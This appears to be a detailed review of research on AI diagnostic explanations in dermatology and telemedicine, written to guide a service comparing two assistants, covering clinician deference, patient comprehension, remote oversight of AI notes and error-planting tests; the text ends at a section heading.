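Wrong answers from the assistant hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Their figures don't fully support this, because physicians who started at 11.5% accuracy could not fall much further. A physician who swapped their own wrong diagnosis for the assistant's wrong one would count as unaffected, but the swap could still harm a patient if the physician had suspected something serious and the assistant suggested something trivial. A better measure would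 be how often physicians adopted the assistant's wrong diagnosis.

The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task, is stronger evidence that expertise helps. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the assistant was right. After adjustment, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But the label also covers participants who made their own mistakes on the cases the assistant got wrong, so the gap partly reflects the students' weaker diagnostic skills.

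Written explanations helped the physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without the assistant, and the benefit remained when the assistant was wrong. A physician who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can refer those patients, so this benefit may matter more than a few points of accuracy. But only about 40 physicians saw written explanations, and the correlation does not show that physicians who said they were 80% sure were right 80% of the time.

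Both the explanations and the classifier affected fairness. The researchers had trained the classifier to perform similarly across skin tones, and with its help the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin shrank from 3.2 to 1.7 points among lay participants and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians. Xu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which an assistant that was right only 47% of the time widened the gap among physicians.

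### Judging before seeing the answer

In a commit-first design, people record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to this order or to an AI-first order, in which they saw the assistant's answer immediately and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, differing by half a point for lay participants and two points for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

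The order may still have affected how much people deferred. When the answer came first, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people, which was not a significant difference, and 19 points higher among physicians given written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, describes the physician result as a weak point in the protection that expertise gives. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so 19 points amounts to three or four people.

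Deferential lay participants had also been less accurate before they saw the assistant, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the rest. The researchers infer that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. That is plausible, but the result follows partly from how "deferential" was defined, because people who are good at recognising moles are more likely to get at least one of the assistant's two wrong cases right and so not be classed as deferential.

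Asking for a first judgement takes little effort, so the service could adopt it even if the evidence for it is modest. Before showing the patient any diagnosis, its app could ask what they think the mole is and what worries them about it. The answer might also give the practitioner useful history. In Zewe's article, the researchers suggest that the software should then point out other conditions to consider instead of arguing for one. A first judgement is a weaker safeguard for patients than for clinicians, since the lay participants were wrong about three moles in ten without help.

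### Why written reasoning helped radiologists

Physicians in the skin experiment gained least from written explanations, while the radiologists Spitzer and colleagues tested gained most from step-by-step reasoning. No experiment has varied the possible causes of this difference one at a time, but some of them have better support than others.

The most likely cause of the difference is whether the model that made the diagnosis also wrote the text. In the radiology trial, reasoning step by step made GPT-4's own diagnoses more accurate, whereas GPT-4V's text could not improve a diagnosis that the skin classifier had already made. Assistant A's rationale also comes from a second model, so its vendor should not cite the radiology trial as evidence for the rationale.

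The cases differed too. The radiologists had a short description of each patient, so the reasoning could connect symptoms to the scan. The skin photographs came without even the patient's age, so the text could do little more than list what the physician could already see.

Expertise may also have mattered, because the radiologists were working in their own specialty and the primary care physicians were not. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless lesions, was 79.9% with an AI's answers and 82.7% when explanations were added, though 20 of them did worse with the explanations. Khanna (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, estimates that when the AI is wrong, competent physicians who are suitably unsure of themselves lose the most from explanations, at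 12.4 points. Expertise is therefore not a reliable safeguard, even if it helps on average.

The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the confidence interval for the skin physicians includes a small benefit from written explanations.

### Whether people choose suitable care

Patients need to decide whether and how soon to see someone about a skin condition, but they rarely need to name it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between melanoma and nevus may not reflect this decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what care the person needed, from self-care up to an ambulance, and which conditions the participants had considered. Three groups used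 a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

Given the full scenario, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose care about as well as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

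The transcripts show two points at which information was lost. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those users added more later. Second, users had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. A patient given B's list of three diagnoses might have the same difficulty, while A makes the choice for the patient by giving only one.

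Small changes in wording also affected the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One chatbot conversation ended with advice to seek emergency care, and the other with advice to lie down in a dark room.

The study used models from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions and give more consistent advice. Participants also imagined being ill, which may have made them less careful than real patients. The study compared chatbots with ordinary sources and did not vary the explanations, so it cannot show which explanation format works best. It does show that a system's accuracy on complete cases is a poor guide to what people will do with it.

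Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. Exam questions on the same conditions did not. In several cases the chatbot scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20%. When GPT-4o played the patients, it named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and its scores on each scenario were unrelated to theirs. A vendor's tests on simulated patients therefore can't replace tests on people.

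### Feeling informed and being informed

Patients may rate an explanation highly because it is easy to read. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) studied an explanation's content separately from its format. They tested members of the public and medical students using fictitious patients and QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and history.

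Rago and colleagues compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that changes one factor at a time. Participants saw SHAP as a chart and Occlusion-1 as either a chart or text, and said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the formats were compared separately, only the text version of Occlusion-1 was rated higher than the SHAP chart, so people seem to have preferred the text rather than the simpler method. An earlier study that Rago and colleagues cite found that lay users preferred pictures but often misread them.

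Readable text can still confuse patients. Joyce, one of the fictitious patients, is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, trouble swallowing and a poor appetite. Her risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet is 31.9%. The text attributes 30.8 percentage points of the risk to her trouble swallowing, 28.7 to her age, 22.1 to her indigestion, 17.7 to smoking and 11.3 to her poor appetite. These figures add up to more than 110, over three times her actual risk. Each one is correct by itself, because it describes the effect of changing that factor while the others stay the same. A patient who reads them as shares of the risk will be badly confused, and would discover the mistake only if someone asked a question that tested it.

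Explanations also make people feel better about a consultation. In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, Guo and Chen (2025) gave 249 people a consultation with an AI, a physician or a physician working with AI. In all three cases, adding an explanation improved ratings of the diagnosis, the relationship and the participants' emotions. The explanation covered the symptoms needed to confirm the diagnosis, the alternatives, the treatment options and the recommended medicine. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from learning about treatment, which a short explanation of a mole diagnosis would not provide. The ratings also don't show whether participants would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

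### When the doctor and the software disagree

A patient may see the assistant's answer as well as the practitioner's, either in the app or by asking a chatbot at home. In an experiment led by Penn State researchers, 135 US adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor (Tutella 2026, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*). Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, and a second AI then agreed or disagreed. Agreement made the recommendation seem more credible, while disagreement made the medicine seem less certain and the doctor lazier. Both effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like.

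These reactions did not depend on whether the practitioner or the assistant was right. If patients react the same way when a practitioner catches a melanoma that the assistant calls a nevus, they could doubt a correct diagnosis. The researchers suggest explaining why the assistant might give a different answer, for example because it was trained mostly on white patients. The service could test a sentence such as "The software suggested a harmless mole, but it cannot feel the raised edge that the doctor asked you about."

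Patients also care about when the doctor looks at the AI's output. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) describes two experiments in which 489 and 570 people in Germany imagined eye examinations. In the first, they trusted decisions less when the AI suggested a diagnosis (5.00 on a 7-point scale) than when it only highlighted features in the images (5.37). In the second, this gap appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor assessed the images first. Participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly in either experiment. Telling patients that the doctor formed an opinion before seeing the AI's output may therefore help preserve their trust, if this is true.

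### A test with the service's own patients

The service can test three versions of the messages, one with A's rationale, one with B's factors rewritten in plain words, and one with only the diagnosis and the next step. Each participant would read a mix of right and wrong messages about photographed moles and choose, for each mole, whether to leave it alone, book a routine appointment or book an urgent one. A dermatologist's choice for each case would be the right answer. Results for right and wrong messages need separate columns, as do choices of too little and too much care.

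The number of wrong messages determines how large the test must be. To detect a difference like the 6.5 points between written explanations and the answer alone, from a baseline of about 50%, the service would need roughly 920 readings of wrong messages per version. If each participant read 12 messages, four of them wrong, that would take at least 230 people per version. Detecting a 15-point difference would take only about 170 readings per version.

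Participants should also state how sure they are, from 0% to 100%, so that the service can check whether people who say 90% are right nine times in ten. When they describe the next step in their own words, as required for patient messages, they should include what would make them get in touch again.

The service should separately test whether patients would get in touch again, because if the AI wrongly diagnoses a nevus and the practitioner agrees, only the patient can still catch the mistake. After the main questions, it could tell participants that six weeks have passed and the mole has grown, and ask what they would do. If fewer people would come back after reading A's fluent reasons for a nevus than after reading the diagnosis alone, the reasons would probably delay care for patients with a missed melanoma, even if participants liked reading them.

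## Explanations for clinicians who work by telemedicine

The remote practitioner who approves the message to the woman with the mole has only the information on the screen, and can't fill gaps in an explanation by examining her, as a dermatologist in the room could.

### What video leaves out

A remote examination can miss signs that matter in diagnosing a sore throat. Many doctors use the Centor score to decide who needs a test for strep throat, a bacterial infection treated with antibiotics. The score gives one point each for fever, no cough, swollen and tender lymph nodes in the neck, and pus or swelling on the tonsils. A modified version also includes age. Patients can report a fever or cough, but someone has to feel the neck and look at the tonsils.

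In *Assessment of Centor criteria for a sore throat*, Woldan-Gradalska, Gradalski and colleagues had two physicians score each of 189 patients in Sweden, the first by video and the second in person. Neither knew the other's findings. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.47 and 0.58 for the lymph nodes, the tonsils and the total score, and higher for fever and cough. Agreement on the total was no better when conditions for the video assessment were adequate, so better lighting or a better connection may not help.

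The University of Gothenburg's *Digital healthcare consultations not enough for safe assessment of tonsillitis* draws a stronger conclusion than its design can support. Two physicians who both examined a patient in person would sometimes disagree too. The study had no such pair for comparison, so its results can't show how much of the disagreement came from the video.

A smaller American study, *Feasibility of utilizing the Modified Centor Criteria in adult virtual care* (Allabban, Shah and colleagues, 2025), found better agreement. It compared in-person and remote scores for 40 adults and reported a kappa of 0.68 on whether the patient scored at least 2, the threshold for testing. But trained research assistants had photographed the throat and felt the neck for the remote clinicians. Allabban and colleagues note that without that help, missing both the nodes and the pus could change the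 score by two points. A patient with a true score of 3, and so a 28% to 35% chance of strep, would then score 1 and go untested. Neither the in-person nor the remote clinicians recommended testing for two of the five patients who had strep.

Remote scores can still sort patients by risk. In *Use of the McIsaac Score to Predict Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, Pecina, Nigon and colleagues (2021) compared McIsaac scores, which are similar to Centor scores, from nurses' phone calls, electronic visits and clinic visits. They reported no difference between the types of visit in the percentage of positive strep tests.

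An explanation for a remote clinician has to distinguish a normal finding from a missing one. "No swollen lymph nodes" and "nobody has felt the neck" both add zero points to a Centor score, but only the first is a reason to reassure the patient. If the software writes "no swollen lymph nodes" when nobody has felt the neck, the clinician cannot detect the error from that sentence alone.

### Three ways of working remotely

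What a remote clinician needs from an explanation also depends on whom they can ask.

| Arrangement | What the clinician can do | What the explanation has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Live video with the assistant's output on screen | Question the patient and look through the camera | Findings to confirm during the call |
| Later review of an AI interview | Read the transcript, look at photographs and contact the patient if necessary | The patient's own words, and what is missing |
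| Written advice to another clinician | Ask a colleague who can examine the patient | An answer to the colleague's question, and what to examine next |

The telehealth service choosing between A and B relies mainly on later review. When its dermatologist takes a doubtful case, they reply to the general practitioner with written advice.

### The strep throat experiment

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) describes a randomised comparison of explanations for remote clinicians. The 121 participants were US telehealth providers (48 physicians, 60 physician assistants and 13 nurse practitioners). For each of eight written cases with a smartphone photograph of the throat, they decided whether the patient had strep and chose between supportive care, antibiotics and a strep test.

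For the first four cases, participants saw the Centor score. For the other four, they saw a positive or negative strep diagnosis from a mock-up AI, along with one of three explanations. One gave accuracy figures for the AI and a rapid strep test. Another was a bar chart showing how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue had counted for or against strep. The third was four example photographs, two with the same diagnosis as the patient and two with the opposite one.

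| | Centor score | Accuracy figures | Weighted factors | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Cases without strep identified | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Cases without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Trust (7-point scale) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Self-rated understanding (7-point scale) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

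Much of the jump from 10% to about 60% comes from how the two aids worded their advice. For patients who did have strep, the Centor display gave a likelihood of 11% to 17%. A clinician who believed that figure should have answered "negative", and most did. The AI display gave the answer "positive". The researchers had also written the AI's answers by hand and made them all correct, so agreeing with the AI could only help participants. Because no group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, the experiment can't show that the explanations helped.

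Participants followed the AI more often than the Centor score but trusted it less. When shown accuracy figures or weighted factors, they also ordered more tests for patients without strep, with the rate rising from 30% to 45% or 51%. For every 1,000 such patients, that would mean 150 to 210 extra tests, most of them requiring a trip that telemedicine was supposed to avoid. The extra tests are needless only in hindsight, because participants didn't know that the AI was always right, and a clinician who cannot examine the patient has good reason to check unfamiliar software.

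The example photographs did best. Participants who saw them recognised more of the cases without strep than those who saw weighted factors, and neither trust nor testing differed significantly from the levels with the Centor score. This gives some support to showing the closest nevus beside the closest melanoma, although the researchers did not choose the opposite examples for their similarity to the patient's throat. It also counts slightly against B, which displays weighted factors. However, trust and testing did not differ significantly among the three AI displays, and because the experiment included no wrong advice, it cannot show which display helps clinicians catch errors.

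### When the patient's story changes during the call

Independent reviewers preferred the AI's recommendations to the physicians' overall in a study of 461 virtual urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online clinic. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat and then had a video visit. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) recorded why reviewers preferred one recommendation over the other in 111 visits where the ratings differed and at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI did better in 71 of these and the physician in 40.

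Physicians mostly lost marks for omissions, such as not ordering a needed test or treating without one (22.8% of cases) and not referring the patient for in-person care (15.2%). The AI lost marks for sending patients to the emergency department unnecessarily (8.0%). It also did worse when patients told the physician something different from what they had typed (6.2%), or when the video showed a different diagnosis, such as thrush in the mouth (4.4%).

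The physicians had to scroll down to see the software's recommendations, and nobody knows whether they read them. The study therefore compares the software's first recommendations with the physicians' final decisions, and it can't show whether reading the recommendations would have improved those decisions. K Health, which makes the software, paid for the study, and its employees conducted the case reviews.

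Explanations are more useful when they list their reasons, because a rationale written before the call can be out of date by the end of it. If the rationale includes "no shortness of breath (typed answer, 9:14)" and the patient then says that she gets breathless on the stairs, the physician can see which conclusion no longer holds. A rationale of only "low-risk viral infection" would not show the physician what to correct.

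The software also withheld its recommendations in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, about one in five. In these visits, it estimated a mid-range chance that the patient needed emergency care and suggested only that the physician consider a referral. Withholding recommendations in such cases is sensible, but it would help the physician more to know which answers made the case uncertain.

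### Reviewing an AI's interview afterwards

In asynchronous oversight, a clinician later reviews what an AI gathered and proposed, and the AI's proposals reach the patient only with the clinician's approval. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with AMIE, Google's experimental system for diagnostic conversations. Their version interviews the patient by text but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or individual advice, then drafts a note and a message to the patient. A physician edits both and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

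To design the review screen, the researchers interviewed 10 outpatient physicians with 6 to more than 30 years of experience and asked each to sketch the screen they would want. All 10 preferred a SOAP note, a standard format they knew from training. Its four parts are Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and examination findings), Assessment (the likely diagnoses and the reasons for them) and Plan (the next steps). For the forearm mole, "bigger since spring" would go under Subjective and "notched edge in photograph" under Objective.

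The physicians also wanted to edit every part of the note and to read the full conversation so they could follow how the AI had reached its conclusions. The final screen had the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the patient message on the right.

The researchers then ran 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Each actor went through the same scenario with AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to withhold advice. Experienced physicians reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and other physicians rated the outcome.

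AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios according to an automated grader, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Raters scored overall quality favourably in 68.3% of scenarios for AMIE, 35.0% for the physicians and 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This score included the reviewer's edits and decision. The comparison favours AMIE because the clinicians had no training in typed interviews or in withholding advice, which physicians don't normally do. Google also paid for the study and employed the researchers.

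The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's list of diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. This may be partly statistical, because a list that starts out good has more room to get worse than to get better. Reviewers also edited for length, often by deleting AMIE's reasons for its ranking. Physicians who ask to see an AI's reasoning may therefore not want it in the patient's record. A product could instead show the reasons in a panel beside the note.

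The rate of invented or misremembered details was 12.5% for AMIE, and 21% and 14.3% for the two groups of clinicians. In one case AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, as less likely. Anyone who read only the note would have seen a sensible argument against a dangerous diagnosis, and would have needed the transcript to discover that it was wrong. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected such errors, but they based this on their impression from reading the cases and did not count the errors that reviewers missed.

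Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. Typed consultations are slow, so the saving over a phone call or video visit could be smaller. AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review. In interviews, seven reviewers described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once. They wanted bullet points instead of long paragraphs, and options beyond sending the message or requesting a follow-up, such as ordering a test or calling the patient.

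### In a working clinic

AMIE has since talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with it up to five days before their visit. This version did discuss possible diagnoses with the patients. A physician watched each conversation live and never had to stop one. Each patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary that included the possible diagnoses.

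Eight weeks later, physicians who had not seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had listed that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments (90%) and had put it first for 55 (56%). The 90% partly measures agreement with clinicians, because no test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 cases. In those cases the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement, and the treating clinicians had received AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases than in the 46 that a test had confirmed.

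The clinicians returned 60 surveys about individual visits, and in 16 of them (27%) they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. The true share may be higher, since clinicians who ignored the material had less reason to fill in a survey. Clinicians rated the material as helpful in 75% of the other 44 surveys, and in 57% they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. In interviews, clinicians compared the summaries to those of a third-year medical student and described visits in which they spent less time gathering facts and more time checking them.

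Clinicians left some of the material unread because of how it was delivered. Research staff emailed the transcripts, which often arrived outside the time that clinicians set aside for preparation. At Cedars-Sinai, the recommendations were further down the page. A buyer should therefore find out where and when an explanation appears, and ask the vendor for logs of how often clinicians open it.

### Advice from one clinician to another

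A clinician who asks a distant colleague for advice can usually examine the patient, so a good reply tells them what to look for. Hart, in *International Telemedicine Program* (2026), compared physicians' and AI replies to 50 written consultations from clinicians in Africa. Volunteer physicians in the United States had answered the consultations as part of the programme's normal work, and Hart entered the same case descriptions into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians.

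OpenEvidence listed possible diagnoses in 41 of its 50 replies and warning signs in 26, while the physicians listed diagnoses in 12 and warning signs in 4. OpenEvidence suggested next diagnostic steps in all 50 replies, and the physicians did so in 42. In 34 cases, the African clinicians had asked for a wider range of possible causes, but the physicians seldom gave them a list.

Hart checked whether each element was present but not whether it was correct, so a reply with five wrong diagnoses would have scored the same as one with five right ones. A long list may also include tests that a rural clinic can't perform. Hart proposes that AI supply the complete list and physicians choose what is feasible, which is reasonable but untested.

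Ba Srada and colleagues systematically reviewed AI support for clinicians in remote consultations and found only six studies, including the strep throat experiment, the Cedars-Sinai visits and Hart's comparison. One study, the K Health cohort of 102,059 visits, contributed almost all of the encounters. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for diagnostic performance and very low for referrals, testing and clinicians' confidence. None of the six studies showed that AI reduced unnecessary referrals. The reviewers also cite a 2026 trial in Kenyan primary care in which help from a language model improved the process of care but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

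### What a remote rationale should contain

Of these studies, only the strep throat experiment varied the explanation, so no trial has established what an explanation for remote clinicians should best contain. But the failures described above suggest what to include. If a man sends the service a photograph of a mole on his calf, and the assistant's first diagnosis is a nevus, a remote clinician needs six things before reassuring him.

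| Content | Example for the calf mole | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Facts traceable to the patient's words | "Had it since school"; "my wife thinks it's darker" (both linked to the chat) | A symptom drops out between the interview and the note |
| What nobody has examined | Nobody has felt the mole or seen it through a dermatoscope; no photographs of his other moles | The reader takes a missing finding for a normal one |
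| The dangerous alternative, with evidence for and against it | Melanoma: less likely because of the even border and single colour; possible darkening counts against this | The note argues against a serious disease from incomplete facts |
| Uncertainty | 4 in 100 lesions with this score were melanoma; a clear answer about darkening would change the estimate | A bare "negative" or an unexplained percentage |
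| What would trigger an in-person visit | He confirms the darkening, the mole bleeds, or a second photograph is still blurred | The reviewer orders a visit for everyone, or for no one |
| A matching patient message | "This is probably a harmless mole, but we need to know whether it has become darker" | The message is more reassuring than the note |

A dermatoscope is the lit magnifier dermatologists use to examine moles. The service would have to take the figure of 4 in 100 from its own results, and its dermatologist would have to set the triggers.

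The links to the chat help the most because they let the practitioner check a fact in seconds, but they don't reveal facts that the note leaves out. To guard against such omissions, the assistant could display every answer that counts against its diagnosis, whether or not the rationale uses it. In this case, the practitioner shouldn't send any reassurance until someone has asked the man about his wife's remark.

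The patient message needs its own check because a reviewer can change the diagnosis in the note and forget to change the message. The software could mark the message as out of date whenever someone edits the assessment or plan.

Neither product includes everything on this list. The model that writes A's rationale receives only the photograph and the classifier's answer, so it can't quote the patient. B's factors come from the classifier and don't show what nobody examined. Both vendors could add the missing parts without changing the classifier, but the explanation has to stay short. AMIE's reviewers spent much of their effort cutting text. The six items should fit on one screen, with the transcript available in one tap.

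### Planting errors in the notes

The service can find out whether a rationale helps reviewers catch mistakes by putting known mistakes into test notes. These notes should come from old or scripted cases, never from patients waiting for an answer.

A dermatologist first prepares correct notes, each with its transcript and photograph, and then introduces errors into some of them. An omission removes something the patient said, such as the wife's remark about the colour. An unsupported statement adds a finding nobody established, such as "no change in size" when nobody asked, or "lymph nodes normal" when nobody felt them. The dermatologist keeps only errors that should change what the reviewer does. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because a reviewer can look up a doubtful statement in the transcript but has to read all of it to notice that something is missing.

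To compare a vendor's current note with a version that has all six items, the service would need about 90 spoiled notes per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%. Twelve practitioners could each review 32 notes in each version, eight of them spoiled, for a total of 96 spoiled notes per version. The service should tell the practitioners that some notes contain errors, but not how many. Each practitioner should see a case in only one version, with the versions swapped between practitioners. As in the reader study, such frequent errors will probably inflate the catch rates, but they should do so for both versions.

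The service should count four things:

- **Catches.** The reviewer corrects the error, contacts the patient about it, or changes the plan because of it. Rewording the sentence does not count.
- **Edits.** An independent dermatologist sorts them into those that make the note more accurate, those that make it less accurate, and those that change only the style.
- **Minutes.** The software records the time per note and whether the reviewer opened the transcript.
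- **Needless tests.** These are in-person visits or biopsies that the reviewer orders for lesions known to be harmless, on notes without a planted error.

The results could look like this:

| | Current note | Note with all six items |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 12 of 48 | 22 of 48 |
| Unsupported statements caught | 30 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Average time per note | 3.0 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
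| Needless in-person visits | 34 of 240 | 48 of 240 |

With the fuller note, reviewers catch 60 of the 96 errors instead of 42. If the service reviews 10,000 photographs a year and one note in eight contains an error of this kind, that would mean about 230 more errors caught. It would also add about 130 hours of practitioners' time and, if 9,000 of the lesions are harmless, about 525 needless visits. If one in fifty of the extra catches prevented a missed melanoma, there would be roughly 110 needless visits for each one prevented. Counting only the catches would have missed these visits. The longer list of gaps and triggers may be making reviewers cautious, so the service could try removing one item at a time to see whether the visits fall without losing the catches.

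### How much review to keep after launch

Utah offers one model for relaxing review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a programme in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the physician checks prescriptions after the AI issues them, and after that checks a weekly sample. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) runs for 12 months, exempts the company from certain rules, and explicitly does not endorse the technology.

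These numbers of patients would be too small for moles. If physicians found no dangerous errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 it could be about 0.6%. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 photographs a year would make dangerous errors for about 60 patients a year. Checking afterwards is also more acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, than for a message that has already told someone not to worry about a melanoma. A mole service that adopts stages should base each step on the number of errors found as well as the number of patients seen, and repeat the planted-error test whenever a software update changes the notes.

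## Choosing between systems when accuracy and explanation quality disagree

When one assistant is more accurate and another gives better explanations, a service has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for the better explanations. Some researchers think it should give up none.

### Whether explanations should count

In 2019, Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known argument for choosing the more accurate system. Doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a treatment works, so they rely on trials, and London thinks they should judge software the same way. On this view, choosing a less accurate test because it is easier to understand means missing more disease. Others who favor accuracy point out that doctors prescribe metformin for diabetes without fully knowing how it works. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation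 methods can also falsely reassure clinicians about individual answers.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications for and against requiring explanations, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Critics of the comparison with medicines reply that a drug usually works as well in the clinic as in its trial, whereas software can fail when it moves to another hospital. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed ophthalmologists during development, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Explanations would not have made those images gradable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that others can identify such weaknesses when vendors are open about how they developed a model, rather than from explanations of its answers,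 and that a wrong answer can still come with a sensible explanation. The service needs to test both products on its own patients' photographs, however good their explanations are.

A pneumonia risk model is a harder case for the accuracy-first side. It counted asthma as a sign of lower risk, because doctors had given asthmatic patients intensive care and more of them had survived. The model would have passed an accuracy test on similar records, since its predictions matched what had happened. Somebody had to see how it used asthma to realise that it was unsafe for deciding who needed less care. London replies that the model correctly predicted risk under standard care, and that even a simple model would have learned the danger of asthma from data on treatments. But somebody still has to notice that those data are missing, and an explanation is one way to do so.

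Blackman and Veerapen also argue that requiring explanations can never improve accuracy. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall. This holds for the best models anyone could build, but a buyer has to choose among the products on sale, where the explainable one may be more accurate. The argument also doesn't apply to A or B, because both vendors add explanations to a finished classifier without changing its answers, so its accuracy stays the same.

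The accuracy-first position also assumes that more accurate software leads to better decisions. Hildt describes a randomised trial of the software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those working alone. Hildt suggests that dispatchers may have ignored the alerts because the software gave no reasons for them, because of poor training or because there were many false alarms, but no study has tested these causes.

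Patients are best served by the system that makes the clinician and the software most accurate together. A service choosing a system should value its explanations to the extent that they improve the decisions clinicians make with it or reveal faults that the service can then test for.

### Disagreement, responsibility and consent

Clinicians most want reasons when the software contradicts them. One paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote claims that a physician cannot rationally resolve a disagreement with an unexplained system. That goes too far, because knowing how accurate the system is gives the physician some basis for deciding. Suppose a practitioner is right about 80% of moles and the assistant about 90%, the only possible answers are melanoma and nevus, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the assistant is right 69% of the time:

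(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

The practitioner could follow the assistant, or send these cases to a dermatologist because 31% is a high error rate. A reason specific to the mole could help the practitioner do better than 69% accuracy, for example by revealing that the ruler affected the answer. But Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to distinguish accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, so the service can't assume that its practitioners would use the reason well.

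Clinicians also have to answer for their decisions. Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained software with clinical guidelines, and deny that using such software is a failure of due diligence. The comparison is fair if the vendor publishes what a good guideline does, including the evidence and the patients it covers. The clinician can then justify relying on the assistant for a patient like those in the tests. A's rationale doesn't provide this justification. If the clinician copies it into the record, the record may contain a reason that neither the classifier nor the clinician used.

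The third argument is about consent. Some ethicists hold that patients can't make an informed choice unless they understand how the software reached its diagnosis. Others reply that consent has always required an understanding of risks and benefits, not mechanisms. Blackman and Veerapen note that doctors treat patients whose disease has no known cause, and make some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. In those cases, though, the doctor can at least describe what they looked for and ruled out. The woman with the mole needs to know how likely melanoma is, what a biopsy involves and what could happen if she refuses one, so a well-calibrated probability would help her more than a heat map.

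### What US regulators require

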